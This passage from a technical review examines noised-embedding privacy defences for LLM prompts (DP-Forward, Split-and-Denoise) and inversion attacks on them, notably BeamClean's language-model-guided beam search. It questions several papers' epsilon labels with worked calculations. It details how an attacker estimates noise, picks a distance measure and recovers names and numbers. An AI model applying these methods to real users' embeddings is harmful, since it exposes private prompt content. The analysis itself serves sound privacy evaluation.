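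Reusing the noised version is an old remedy. *RAPPOR* (2014) describes a system for collecting survey-style answers, which stores a randomised answer and builds every later report from it. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) notes that Google used this system in Chrome and Microsoft built a similar safeguard into Windows 10. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) does the same for conversations with language models, where the attacker sees only identical copies of a cached value.

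Caching works less well when the text changes slightly. *RAPPOR* warns that its protection weakens if successive true answers are correlated, and successive drafts of a prompt are nearly always correlated. If a user corrects one word and the client adds fresh noise to the whole new version, every unchanged row gets a second independent draw of noise.

Privacy loss also accumulates when DP-Forward is used for fine-tuning. Each text passes through the model three times, with fresh noise each time, and Du and colleagues account for the total privacy loss. The client could reuse one noised matrix only if the provider stopped updating the layers on the client's side.

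### Accuracy depends on where the noise goes

The main accuracy tests used short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb) and pairs of questions (QQP). The comparison method was differentially private training, usually called DP-SGD, which limits each training example's influence and adds noise to the gradients used to update the model's weights.

| Where the noise goes | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
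|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 62.8% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| After the first layer | 80.7% | 50.2% | 79.1% |
| After the third layer | 84.6% | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| Final output | 90.6% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| Gradients (DP-SGD) | 87.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| No noise | 91.8% | 83.8% | 90.2% |

Adding noise to the final output barely reduces accuracy, but it requires the user's machine to run all of BERT except the small classifier on top. If the noise is added to the input embeddings instead, the user needs only the embedding table, but accuracy falls close to chance on IMDb and is only slightly better on the other two datasets.

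These figures are for a central ε of about 8, which limits what the trained model reveals about any one contributor. Du and colleagues converted their scheme's local guarantee into this central one to compare it fairly with DP-SGD. The conversion assumes that someone shuffles the contributions of many thousands of users so that the provider can't tell who sent what. A person who sends one prompt to a server gets only the local guarantee, which has a larger ε.

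The experiments also updated the layers on the user's side during training. A provider that sees only noised matrices can't do this alone and would need a trusted party or a cryptographic protocol to combine users' updates. Du and colleagues leave a practical method to future work.

A separate set of results, with noise on the final output, gives the local ε directly. The reported accuracies, 87.4 per cent on SST-2 and 81.1 per cent on IMDb, are too high for the stated noise. On a task with two equally common answers, no model can be right more often than Φ(r/2), which is about 80 per cent at ε = 8.

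Half as much noise would explain the reported figures. On SST-2, combining that smaller noise with BERT's own error rate predicts 87.8 per cent at ε = 8 and 77.0 per cent at ε = 4, and the reported figures are 87.4 and 77.4. Most likely the experiments used a sensitivity of C where the proof requires 2C. The noise figure of 0.6 quoted earlier supports this, since it is the standard deviation the exact test gives for a sensitivity of 1. If so, the results labelled ε = 8 have a true ε of about 19.

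### Two inversion attacks without sentence context

Du and colleagues ran two inversion attacks on BERT's input embeddings, again at a translated ε of about 8. The first was the nearest-neighbour attack. The second, taken from Song and Raghunathan, searches for all the tokens at once. It gives each position a set of weights over the whole vocabulary instead of a single token, mixes the embedding table's rows in those proportions, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the mixture is as close as possible to the observed vectors. On deeper layers, it first uses a linear model to map the observed vectors back to a lower layer.

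| Attack on noised input embeddings | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 18.1% | 14.2% | 24.6% |
| Gradient-based | 16.2% | 12.4% | 22.3% |

The gradient-based attack, like the nearest-neighbour attack, recovered 100 per cent of the text from clean embeddings. It still recovered at least 99.8 per cent against a model trained with DP-SGD, which adds no noise to users' later requests. Adding noise to those requests would protect them, but the model was not trained to handle noised inputs. Du and colleagues report that accuracy on SST-2 then falls by about 10 points, to 77.9 per cent.

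DP-Forward also trained a classifier to guess a film's genre from the noised final output. It labelled nearly every review "action" and was right 27.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent without noise.

The gradient-based attack adds little evidence to the nearest-neighbour result. Each row of the embedding table depends on one token, so a search over all positions at once splits into a separate search for the closest row at each position. The nearest-neighbour attack already makes the best guess at each position when the noise is Gaussian and all tokens are equally likely.

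The recovery rates are hard to reconcile with noise scaled to a whole prompt. In a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, nearest-neighbour search finds the right token 18 per cent of the time when the token's vector is about three times as long as σ. If a sequence of 32 rows has a total norm of 1, each row is about 0.18 long and σ would have to be about 0.06. That gives a sequence-level ε above 700, far too high for shuffling to reduce to 8. If each row has length 1, as in the token-level variant, a σ of about 0.3 gives the same recovery rate. The attacks therefore probably ran on embeddings with token-level noise. If so, the near-chance accuracies for input embeddings in the earlier table come from different, much heavier noise.

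Neither attack used sentence context. The attacker's only prior knowledge was BERT's public embedding table, and both attacks minimise a distance, with no term for how plausible the resulting sentence is. At the noise level implied by these recovery rates, an attacker who used context to narrow a position to two equally likely words would pick the right one about 98 per cent of the time.

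## BeamClean: combining a noise model with a language model

BeamClean, which Kale and colleagues published in May 2025, uses sentence context to decode noised embeddings. It scores whole token sequences and uses a language model to measure how plausible each one is. It also estimates the noise from the noised vectors. In one test it recovered 86 per cent of the tokens, compared with 18 per cent for the nearest-neighbour attack.

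### Likelihood times prior

The idea comes from speech recognition and machine translation, where a program has to recover a sentence from a distorted signal. *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models* describes the usual framework, the noisy channel. A source produces a message, a channel turns it into something else, and a decoder looks for the most probable message given the channel's output. Here the message is the prompt, the channel is the user's noise, and the output is the set of vectors the attacker intercepts.

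Write w for a candidate sequence of T tokens, x(w) for its clean vectors and y for the noised vectors. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | y) ∝ π_θ(y | x(w)) · p_LM(w).

The first factor is the likelihood, which is how probable the noised vectors would be if w were the true text. The attacker computes it with a surrogate noise model π, which stands in for the user's real noise. The model's parameters θ might be just the standard deviation. The second factor is the language-model prior. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

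A language model computes the prior one token at a time, multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If the noise is Gaussian and independent at each position, the best sequence is the one that minimises the earlier single-token score, summed over all positions:

Σ_t [ ‖y_t − x(w_t)‖² / 2σ² − ln p_LM(w_t | w_1 … w_(t−1)) ].

### How many rivals the prior removes

The nearest-neighbour attack fails when any rival token is closer to the noised vector than the true token is. Under Gaussian noise, a rival at distance D from the true token is closer with probability Φ(−D/2σ). If D is 4.4σ, this is Φ(−2.2), or 1.4 per cent. With 50,000 rivals at that distance, an average of about 700 would be closer.

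A minority of unlucky noise draws pushes that average up, because the part of the noise that lies along the true token's vector affects every comparison at once. If all the vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, the median number of wrong tokens closer to the noised vector than the true token is about 47. In about 14 per cent of cases no wrong token is closer, so the nearest-neighbour attack recovers that share of tokens.

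To see what the prior adds, let g be the component of the noise in the direction of the rival. The squared distance from the noised vector to the rival is larger than the squared distance to the true token by D² − 2Dg. Once the score includes the prior, the rival wins only if

(D² − 2Dg) / 2σ² < ln(p_rival / p_true),

which rearranges to

g/σ > D/2σ + (σ/D) · ln(p_true / p_rival).

The left side is a standard normal variable. The first term on the right is the old threshold of 2.2, and the second is the prior's contribution. If, given the preceding words, the true token has a probability of 0.1 and each of the 50,000 rivals has a probability of 0.000001, the logarithm is 11.5. Dividing by 4.4 gives 2.6, which raises the threshold from 2.2 to 4.8. The average number of rivals that score higher than the true token falls from about 700 to about 0.04.

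In this example the true token and the 50,000 unlikely rivals account for only 15 per cent of the total probability, so the rest must belong to other plausible words. If eight of these have a probability of 0.1 each, the prior doesn't favour the true token over them, and each still outscores it 1.4 per cent of the time. With these included, the average number of rivals that outscore the true token rises to about 0.15. The attacker therefore picks the right token at least 85 per cent of the time, provided the earlier tokens are correct and the language model's probabilities are accurate.

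The prior's contribution to the threshold is proportional to σ/D, so it grows with the noise. At D = 2σ, unlikely words are still almost never chosen, but each of the eight plausible words scores higher than the true token 16 per cent of the time. With still more noise, the attack outputs whatever text has the highest probability under the language model. That text may be fluent but unrelated to the prompt, so fluency is no evidence that the attack has worked.

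The attacker also can't learn much from distances about whether a particular token is right. On clean hidden states from the small GPT-2 model, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* found that the remaining error differed by about ten orders of magnitude between exact and failed reconstructions, so an attacker could confirm success without seeing the original text. This check fails under noise. With D at 4.4σ in a 4,096-dimensional table, choosing a rival token adds about 19σ² to the expected squared distance, but the noise makes that distance vary by about 90σ². The attacker can still use the gap between the scores of the best and second-best sequences as a rough measure of confidence.

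### Why the timing matters

Other attacks decode the text first and then use a language model to repair it. In *Ask in the Crowd*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) test their defence against a GPT-based attack of this type. The defence hides a noised query among decoys. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* limits the repair to five candidates at each missing position and flags the tokens it fills in as possible errors.

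Repair works well if the first pass got most of the text right. But in the worked example, the true token is among the five nearest only about a quarter of the time, so a program that receives only those five usually can't find it. A program that receives only the decoded text also has no way to detect that a token further down the list was almost as close. BeamClean combines the distance and the prior in one score before it discards any candidate.

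The prior is also effective because, as Asghar and colleagues found, the competing candidates are mostly unrelated words, not near-synonyms. A language model can easily rule out "evanston" in a sentence about a diagnosis but would have more trouble choosing between "anxiety" and "depression".

*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* gives an example where context adds less. It attacks defences that replace words with other words, including CusText+, which draws each replacement from a small set of similar words. At ε = 4 on film reviews, a version of the attack that always took the best candidate without using context recovered 47.0 per cent of the sensitive tokens. Using context to choose among the ten best candidates raised this to 50.3 per cent, and longer lists didn't improve it. The gain may be small partly because similar words tend to fit a sentence about equally well. Some of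 the surrounding words had also been replaced, which made the context less reliable.

### Names and numbers

The prior makes the attack less accurate when the language model assigns the true token a low probability. Suppose the prompt contains a rare surname to which the model assigns a probability of 0.000001, and the model assigns 0.1 to a common word at the same position. The logarithm is now negative, and the threshold falls from 2.2 to −0.4. The common word beats the surname about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent in the nearest-neighbour attack. If there are nine such common words, the surname beats all of them less than 5 per cent of the time.

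The language model prior favours common words, which helps an attacker who wants the most probable sentence but hinders one who only wants a surname. The second attacker could reduce the prior's weight at positions where a name seems likely, or use a language model trained on similar documents. Kale and colleagues suggest specialised priors as future work. A list of a company's customers would also help, since it could raise a surname's probability from one in a million to one in a few thousand.

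Later parts of the prompt can also help. A tokenizer often splits an unusual name into several fragments, and once the first fragment is known, the rest may be easy to predict. If the prompt repeats the name, the language model will give it a much higher probability the second time. This also raises the score of candidate sequences that had the name right the first time, if the attack has not already discarded them.

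Numbers are harder to recover, because context usually narrows down the kind of token that comes next but not the exact token. Suppose context shows that the next token is a three-digit number, with all 1,000 equally likely. The language model has then ruled out about 98 per cent of the 50,000 rival tokens. At D = 4.4σ, an average of 14 other numbers are still closer to the noised embedding than the true one is. The attacker gets about 45 per cent of such tokens right, three times the rate without context. The chance of recovering all of a nine-digit account number made of three such tokens is about 9 per cent.

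The same difficulty appears when software corrects scanned documents. Hemmer, Brachat and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts*, give the example of a receipt on which the scanner misreads "Total" and a price. "Total" is easy to correct because few dictionary words resemble the damaged version, but a price that reads 0.46 could reasonably be 0.45, 0.44 or 0.41.

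They simulated scanning errors in five collections of documents and gave the decoder the true noise model and the true frequency of every word. It still chose the wrong word 8.4 per cent of the time on receipts and 7.1 per cent on forms, and did better on the three collections that consisted mostly of ordinary words. This was partly because scanners misread digits about twice as often as the average character. But when every character had the same error rate, receipts and forms were still the hardest, with 4.7 and 4.2 per cent of words wrong. The comparison with embeddings is imperfect, since two numbers that look alike on paper may have token vectors that are far apart.

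An attack without a prior tends to get common words wrong. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* found that its errors on clean hidden states fell mainly on frequent function words and hardly ever on content words. A language model can correct many of these errors, but the mistakes caused by its prior are more likely to replace a rare word with a common one. The overall token recovery rate may therefore overstate how much of the sensitive content an attacker gets.

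### Estimating the noise from the vectors

To weigh distance against the prior, BeamClean needs an estimate of σ. The attacker does not know which sequence is the true one, so the objective for the noise parameters sums over all of them:

θ̂ = argmax_θ ln Σ_w π_θ(y | x(w)) · p_LM(w).

The best θ makes the observed vectors most probable overall, with plausible sentences counting for more. Codebreaking programs use the same objective. In *Learning to Pronounce Chinese Without a Pronunciation Dictionary* (2020), the hidden sequence is the pronunciation, the observed sequence is the Chinese text, and the unknown parameters are the probabilities that link sounds to characters. A fixed language model over pronunciations guides the search. After 170 rounds on 300,000 characters of text, the method got only 8.6 per cent of test pronunciations right.

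Estimating the noise on embeddings is much easier if the noise has the same strength in every dimension, because there is then only one unknown number and each vector contains thousands of samples of the noise. In a 4,096-dimensional table, subtracting the right token's vector and measuring the remainder gives σ to within about 1 per cent. Subtracting a wrong token's vector raises the estimate by only about 0.2 per cent at D = 4.4σ. The attacker can therefore estimate the noise level from a single vector without knowing any of the text, so keeping σ secret gives the user almost no protection.

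The shape of the noise is also easy to identify. Among 4,096 draws of Laplace noise, about 14 are more than four standard deviations from zero, while the same number of Gaussian draws usually includes none.

Using the right shape for the noise can greatly improve the attack, even without a language model. Against coordinate-wise Laplace noise in thousands of dimensions, switching from straight-line distance to the sum of absolute differences has about the same effect as reducing Gaussian noise by a factor of √2. If the noise in the worked example were Laplace with the same standard deviation, this switch would cut the average number of closer rivals from about 700 to about 47 and raise the recovery rate from 14 to about 57 per cent. Any advantage BeamClean has over a straight-line nearest-neighbour attack on Laplace noise may therefore be partly due to its noise model, not just its language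 model.

More complicated noise would be harder to estimate. In Kale and colleagues' general model, the average noise and its spread can both depend on the token. If the noise can vary that freely, the attacker can't identify a token from one vector, because any token fits perfectly if the attacker assumes that the noise equals the difference between the vector and that token's embedding. The attacker would need many vectors, or some restriction on how the noise can vary. Kale and colleagues' experiments used only noise centred on zero, with the same variance in every dimension.

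### From every sequence to a short list

The sum in the objective has |V|^T terms, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For the seven-token prompt about France and a vocabulary of 128,256, this is about 6 × 10³⁵ sequences. For 32 tokens, the number has 164 digits. Once θ is known, finding the best sequence requires a search over the same |V|^T sequences.

The attacker could avoid the enumeration if the language model predicted each token from only the one before it. A standard algorithm for hidden Markov models could then compute the sum exactly, one position at a time. The work at each position would be proportional to |V|², so the total would be large but would grow only linearly with length. A modern language model uses all the preceding tokens, so the algorithm can't merge two candidates that end in the same token, because they can give different probabilities for the next one. *The Neural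 Noisy Channel* (2016) uses an approximate search for the same reason, with neural models for tasks such as translation.

BeamClean makes two simplifications. The first is to assume causal noise, meaning that the noised vector at each position depends only on the token there and those before it. Schemes that add independent noise to each token meet this condition. The assumption lets the attacker score a sequence from left to right, but does not reduce the number of possible sequences.

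The reduction comes from the second simplification, beam search. At each position, the attack keeps only the B partial sequences with the highest scores and abandons the others. The published algorithm starts with an empty sequence, which has a score of 1, and an initial guess at the noise parameters. It then goes through four steps for each noised vector:

1. Refit the noise parameters. The algorithm takes every partial sequence it has kept, considers every token that could come next, and looks for the θ that makes the current vector most probable, starting from the previous estimate.
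2. Extend each partial sequence with every token in the vocabulary.
3. Score each extension by multiplying the old score by the likelihood of the current vector and by the language model's probability for the new token.
4. Prune the list to the B highest scores.

After the last position, the algorithm returns the sequence with the highest score.

The refitting step differs from the full objective in two ways. As published, its formula gives every partial sequence on the list equal weight, regardless of its score. It also fits only the current vector, although starting from the previous estimate carries over some information from earlier ones. Neither difference matters much when σ is the only unknown, because one vector is enough to estimate it well, but they could matter for a noise model with many parameters.

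Codebreaking methods had already combined pruning and parameter fitting in a similar way. *Feature-based Decipherment for Large Vocabulary Machine Translation* (2015) reports earlier work in which beam search made the fitting much faster, with comparable or slightly better accuracy.

### What the search costs

Kale and colleagues state that the two simplifications reduce the complexity from O(|V|^T) to O(BT). O(BT) is a fair count of language model runs, since one run on a partial sequence gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. With a beam of 20 and a prompt of 32 tokens, the model runs at most 640 times.

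But the O(BT) figure leaves out a factor of |V|, because the algorithm scores every token in the vocabulary as an extension of every sequence it keeps. With a vocabulary of 128,256, that makes about 2.6 million scores at each position and 82 million for the whole prompt. The refitting step goes through the same combinations, possibly several times. Kale and colleagues report that running time in their experiments grows roughly in proportion to both the beam width and the number of candidate tokens, which agrees with the larger count. *Language Models not just for Pre-training* (2020), which applies noisy-channel decoding to text generation, includes the vocabulary factor explicitly.

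Most of these scores take little computation. If the noise is independent at each position, the distance from the noised vector to a row of the embedding table doesn't depend on the earlier tokens, so the attacker can compute it once and use it for every sequence on the list. Kale and colleagues ran their experiments on NVIDIA H100 GPUs and describe the attack as GPU-intensive for large vocabularies and long texts. Still, running a one-billion-parameter model, the size they used, a few hundred times is a modest amount of computation for an attacker targeting a particular prompt.

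A shortlist would reduce the computation further. Both of the noisy-channel papers on neural models use a model that needs less computation to propose a limited number of extensions, and apply the full score only to those. An attacker could use the tokens nearest to each noised embedding as the shortlist, but it would have to be long. In the worked example, a shortlist of the 3,600 nearest tokens includes the true one about 95 per cent of the time and cuts the number of scores by a factor of 14.

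### A prior from a different model

The language model that supplies the prior can be different from the target model the user is talking to, as long as it can predict the kind of text that people put in prompts. It also needs a tokenizer compatible with the target model's, because the noised vectors correspond to the target model's tokens and the prior has to give probabilities for those same tokens.

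Often the attacker can avoid the problem by using a small model from the same family. In their main tests, Kale and colleagues took both the embedding table and the prior from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Larger models in the Llama 3 family have the same 128,256-entry vocabulary, so the small model could supply a prior for attacks on them too.

BeamClean also tests a mismatched pair, with vectors from GPT-2's embedding table and a prior from Llama. It restricts the vocabulary to GPT-2 tokens that have exactly one Llama counterpart and occur in the test dataset. This makes converting between the two vocabularies trivial, but an attacker facing an arbitrary prompt can't rely on such a restriction.

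Without it, translating token by token can give badly wrong probabilities. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, use the sum 111+11=122 as an example. Llama 3's tokenizer treats "122" as one token. If the text so far ends in "12", the model will never continue with "2", because the number was never split that way in its training text. If the target model's tokenizer splits "122" into "12" and "2", a token-by-token prior would rule out the correct answer, even though the language model can do the sum.

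The correct method is to work with the text itself and compute the probability that the language model would generate a text whose tokens, under the target's tokenizer, begin with the candidate sequence. Phan and colleagues found an efficient way to compute this exactly when one vocabulary is an early stage of the other. It needs only a constant number of model runs per token. For two arbitrary vocabularies, their exact method is slow, and they offer a faster approximation based on beam search.

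BeamClean would need such probabilities for every candidate token at every position. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) considers a simple conversion of this kind, which computes probabilities for individual bytes and then combines them into probabilities for the other vocabulary's tokens. It concludes that this would take too much computation for vocabularies of 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, and that errors in approximate byte probabilities would compound. An attacker could reduce the computation by converting the probabilities only for a shortlist of tokens.

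### How an early mistake spreads

The prior for each token depends on the tokens before it, which the attacker has only guessed, so each mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Hemmer and colleagues point out the same weakness in correcting scanned text, where one wrong word distorts the probabilities of the words that follow. Suppose a wrong guess lowers the next true token's prior from 0.1 to 0.0001, while another word that fits the mistaken sentence has a prior of 0.1. At D = 4.4σ, the attacker chooses that word over the true token 26 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent when the context is correct and the priors are equal.

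The wrong guess does limited damage because it affects only the prior. Each noised vector still depends only on its own token, so if the noise on a vector is favourable, the search can identify that token despite the misleading context and recover. Some other attacks lack this protection. *TIGER* (2026) reconstructs text from gradients, the weight adjustments computed in training. In the models it attacks, every later token's internal representation depends on the first token, and if the attack gets that token wrong, it often fails on the rest of the sequence.

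Beam search reduces the risk by keeping alternatives. In "Tell me about France's capital", the words before "France" barely narrow down the subject. Suppose 1,000 tokens are equally likely at that point and the language model rules out the others. At D = 4.4σ, "France" has the best score only 45 per cent of the time, as with the three-digit numbers, but it is among the best 20 about 85 per cent of the time. If the search keeps 20 candidates and "France" is one of them, the next tokens, "'s" and "capital", make it much more likely than most of the other candidates. In the remaining 15 per cent or so of cases, the search drops "France" before reaching those tokens and doesn't reconsider it.

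The beam's 20 places also have to cover uncertainty at earlier positions. If two positions each have 20 plausible candidates, there are 400 combinations, and the search discards at least 380 of them. A wider beam discards fewer, but the computation grows in proportion to its width. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that their beam reduces the spread of errors but does not eliminate it.

The first few tokens are especially prone to error because the language model has little or no preceding text to use. An attacker who knows the target's chat template can partly compensate by giving it to the language model as the opening context. The model then assigns more probability to text that reads like a user's question or request, so the search starts from a more accurate prior.

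## What BeamClean recovered, and what its tests leave unsettled

Kale and colleagues compared BeamClean with the nearest-neighbour attack on the MRPC news sentences, which Mai and colleagues also used, and on PAPILLON, a privacy benchmark of user prompts that contain personal details. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the prior throughout, and a beam width of 20 for the two runs on Llama vectors from MRPC.

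| Text and vectors | Noise | Stated ε | Nearest neighbour | BeamClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, Llama vectors | Gaussian | 15 | 42.1% | 74.3% |
| MRPC, Llama vectors | Laplace | 8.5 | 18% | 86% |
| PAPILLON prompts | Laplace | 8.5 | 1.9% | 60.0% |
| MRPC, GPT-2 vectors | Laplace | about 9.6 | 17% | 77% |

The PAPILLON row gives the share of personal details recovered, and the other rows give the share of tokens recovered. BeamClean recovered more than nearest neighbour at every noise level in these tests. The GPT-2 figures come from the noise level where its lead was largest.

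### How much the language model contributed

Under Gaussian noise, if all tokens are equally likely, the nearest token is already the best guess an attacker can make from one vector. BeamClean's extra 32 percentage points must therefore come from something other than the vector. The obvious source is the language-model prior, but the gain could also come from limiting which tokens the attack considers, since a shorter list leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. Kale and colleagues write that a larger candidate pool would improve the results further, which implies that they limited it, but they don't explain how they chose the candidates.

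A limit of this kind could have a large effect. In the simplified embedding table used earlier, where all vectors are equally long and at right angles, a nearest-neighbour success rate of 42.1 per cent over 128,256 tokens means that tokens lie about 6σ apart. At the same noise level, a search over only 3,000 tokens would be right 74 per cent of the time, provided the true token is always on the list. A fixed word list could in principle produce the whole gain without a language model.

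If the attack builds such a list only from the tokens closest to each noised vector, it uses no outside information, and its success is due to the prior. If the list comes from the tokens in the test sentences, the attack has information that a real intruder would lack. The first case is more likely, because the stated vocabulary for the Llama runs on MRPC is the full 128,256 tokens.

On that reading, 74.3 per cent is a rather modest result, because a language model usually narrows the next word of a news sentence to far fewer than 3,000 plausible candidates. The search probably lost many tokens at the start of sentences or after earlier mistakes. An attacker with a wider beam or a larger language model could well do better.

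The prior alone can't explain the Laplace result. The nearest-neighbour attack's success depends on the strength of the noise but hardly at all on its shape. Each Llama-3.2-1B vector has 2,048 numbers, so the component of the noise in any one direction is a sum of many small terms, which is close to normally distributed whether each term is Laplace or Gaussian. The attack's lower success rate under Laplace noise, 18 per cent against 42.1 per cent under Gaussian noise, therefore means that the Laplace noise was stronger. In the simplified table, its standard deviation would be about 20 per cent larger. Yet BeamClean recovered more tokens under the Laplace noise, with the same sentence collection and the same prior.

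The likely reason is that nearest neighbour used straight-line distance instead of the sum of absolute differences. In the simplified table, switching to the correct measure would raise recovery from 18 to about 69 per cent without a language model. If BeamClean fitted a Laplace-shaped noise model in this run, as seems likely, the prior and any limit on candidates need to explain only the remaining 17 points.

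Kale and colleagues report no ablation (a run with one component removed) that would check this estimate. The simplest would be to decode each Laplace-noised vector to the nearest token by the sum of absolute differences, which takes no more effort than the nearest-neighbour attack they did run. Running BeamClean with a prior that makes every token equally likely would show how much the original prior contributes in both the Gaussian and Laplace tests.

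The missing comparison limits what the result shows about other defences. Split-and-Denoise uses spherical noise, for which straight-line distance is the correct measure, so an attacker gains nothing by using another. Kale and colleagues conclude that defences with constant noise may be much more vulnerable than Mai and colleagues' tests suggest. They are probably right, but the jump from 18 to 86 per cent is a poor guide to how much more vulnerable those defences are.

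The Gaussian run is a better guide, because spherical noise in hundreds of dimensions has an almost constant length and so is nearly the same as Gaussian noise. In Qu and colleagues' measurements on BERT, a nearest-neighbour rate of 42 per cent falls between η = 100 and η = 125. If sentence context helped as much with BERT as it did with Llama's vectors, an attacker would recover about three-quarters of the tokens at that noise level. This is only a rough estimate, because BERT has a smaller vocabulary and different spacing between tokens.

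DP-Forward also uses Gaussian noise. Its nearest-neighbour rate on short film reviews was 18.1 per cent, almost the same as in BeamClean's Laplace run, but an attacker on DP-Forward who adds a language model should expect a rate much lower than 86 per cent.

### Personal details

The PAPILLON test comes closer to what a user cares about, because it counts names and other identifying details and ignores function words. A judge language model checks the attacker's reconstruction for personal details from the original prompt. The score is the number it finds divided by the number in the clean prompt, averaged over all prompts. Nearest neighbour scored 1.9 per cent and BeamClean 60.0 per cent. Kale and colleagues note that a defender who ran only the nearest-neighbour attack would believe that nearly all the personal data was safe. They also say that less than a third was protected from BeamClean,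 but their score of 60.0 per cent implies that 40 per cent was.

The gap is wider than for single tokens partly because a personal detail usually spans several tokens. An attacker who recovers 18 per cent of tokens would get all three tokens of a name 0.6 per cent of the time, while one who recovers 86 per cent would do so 64 per cent of the time. The two PAPILLON scores are roughly what one would expect from the MRPC token rates for details two or three tokens long. An attacker who used the correct distance but no language model would recover a three-token name about 33 per cent of the time.

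This also helps explain why the prior did not ruin the recovery of names. In the earlier example with a rare surname, a common word beat the true token 66 per cent of the time, because the noise was strong enough for the prior to override the vector. In this test, the noise was effectively much weaker once the attacker used the correct distance. With the same prior probabilities, a common word would win only about 3 per cent of the time. The attacker can identify most of the names from the vectors, and the prior does little harm. Under heavier noise, the recovery of personal details could fall faster than the overall token recovery rate.

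The judge's scoring adds some uncertainty. *Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences* (Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same framework but defines the score as the percentage of the reconstructed text that is personal information, divided by the percentage in the original. An invented name then counts as much as the real one. This would favour BeamClean, because a language model readily fills a gap with a plausible name, whereas nearest neighbour tends to produce unrelated words. Kale and colleagues describe their score as a count of leaked strings, which should exclude inventions if the judge checks each string against the original. Counting exact matches of names and numbers would remove this uncertainty.

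### The run with a different language model

Only the GPT-2 run, which used Laplace noise with a scale of 0.6, supports the claim that the attacker does not need the target model. In the other runs, the prior came from the target model.

Kale and colleagues don't give the size of the restricted vocabulary for this run. If it had 10,000 tokens, using GPT-2's full vocabulary of 50,257 with the same noise would reduce the nearest-neighbour rate from 17 to about 9 per cent. BeamClean's rate would also fall, but by less, because the prior would rule out many of the added tokens.

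Using the correct distance probably explains most of the gain here too. With 10,000 candidates in the simplified table, it would raise recovery from 17 to about 57 per cent. The remaining gain of about 20 points is evidence that a prior from a different model helps. That is still useful, and there is no obvious reason the prior must come from the target. But the run provides little evidence about the harder case of an unrestricted vocabulary.

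Results on MRPC may also overstate how much any prior helps. The collection consists of published news and has been public for many years, so Llama's training data may include some of the sentences. A model predicts text from its training data better than new text, and an attacker would not have that advantage with a private prompt.

### What the ε values mean

Several signs suggest that the noise labels are wrong. Wrong labels wouldn't change the recovery rates, since both attacks worked on the same noise levels, but they could mislead anyone who compares these results with other papers or uses them to choose a noise setting.

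For the Gaussian runs, Kale and colleagues give the classical formula for σ in an appendix and state that it holds for ε between 0 and 1, but they report results at ε = 15. The appendix doesn't give the values of δ or the sensitivity, so readers can't recompute σ from it.

The nearest-neighbour rate allows a rough check. At ε = 15 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula sets σ to about 0.32 times the sensitivity, so even the two farthest tokens are only 3.1σ apart. In the simplified table, nearest neighbour would recover between 1 and 2 per cent of the tokens at that distance. The reported 42.1 per cent would require a distance of about 6σ. For the formula to give that distance at the same ε, δ would have to be at least 0.05, which is thousands of times larger than the usual choice. Real token vectors are less regular than those in the simplified table, but the discrepancy is large.

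The Laplace labels can be checked more directly, because the GPT-2 run gives both the scale and ε. The Laplace mechanism sets the scale to Δ₁/ε, so a scale of 0.6 at ε = 9.6 implies a sensitivity of

Δ₁ = 0.6 × 9.6 ≈ 5.8.

This should be the largest sum of absolute differences between any two token vectors. Each vector in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so a sum of 5.8 means that even the two tokens farthest apart differ by an average of only 0.0075 per coordinate.

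Token vectors in models of this type differ by much more than the implied sensitivity. In *Stable Language Model Pre-training by Reducing Embedding Variability*, Chung, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained several GPT-2 models from scratch with 384 coordinates per vector. The coordinates within a token's vector had an average standard deviation of 0.087 to 0.089. If two tokens have independent, normally distributed coordinates with that spread, they differ by about 0.1 per coordinate on average. Over 768 coordinates, these differences add up to about 76, or thirteen times the implied sensitivity.

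This is an estimate, and the released GPT-2 table may have a different spread. Token vectors also share some of their variation, and subtracting one vector from another cancels the shared part. Even if half the variance were shared, a typical pair would still be about 54 apart, and the sensitivity depends on the farthest pair, whose distance is larger.

BeamClean's own results suggest a similar distance. Laplace noise with a scale of 0.6 has a standard deviation of 0.85. For nearest neighbour to recover 17 per cent of the tokens from a list of 10,000, typical tokens must be about 4 standard deviations apart, which is a straight-line distance of 3.4. If the differences between coordinates are roughly normal, the sum of absolute differences is again about 76.

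The most probable explanation is that Kale and colleagues used the straight-line sensitivity, Δ₂, where the Laplace mechanism requires Δ₁. If typical tokens are 3.4 apart in a straight line, 5.8 is a plausible distance for the farthest pair. The Llama run also fits this explanation, because its nearest-neighbour rate implies a sensitivity about 1.2 times the typical straight-line distance. In 2,048 dimensions, the correct Δ₁ would be at least 36 times that distance.

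If this is right, the noise labelled ε = 9.6 has a true ε of at least about 127, and the noise labelled 8.5 has a true ε of about 250 or more. A simpler calculation also suggests that the second label is too low. If the true ε were 8.5 and all 128,256 tokens were equally likely, no attack could be right more than 3.7 per cent of the time. Tokens in news sentences are not equally likely, so a higher rate is possible, but nearest neighbour reached 18 per cent without deliberately using word frequency.

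BeamClean's results therefore don't show that an attacker can recover 86 per cent of the tokens from vectors whose noise actually guarantees ε = 8.5. Coordinate-wise Laplace noise would have to be about thirty times stronger to provide that guarantee, and the vectors would then contain almost nothing to decode. For comparisons across papers, the nearest-neighbour rate indicates more reliably how much noise the vectors had, as long as the vocabularies are similar in size.

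### Whether anyone would use this much noise

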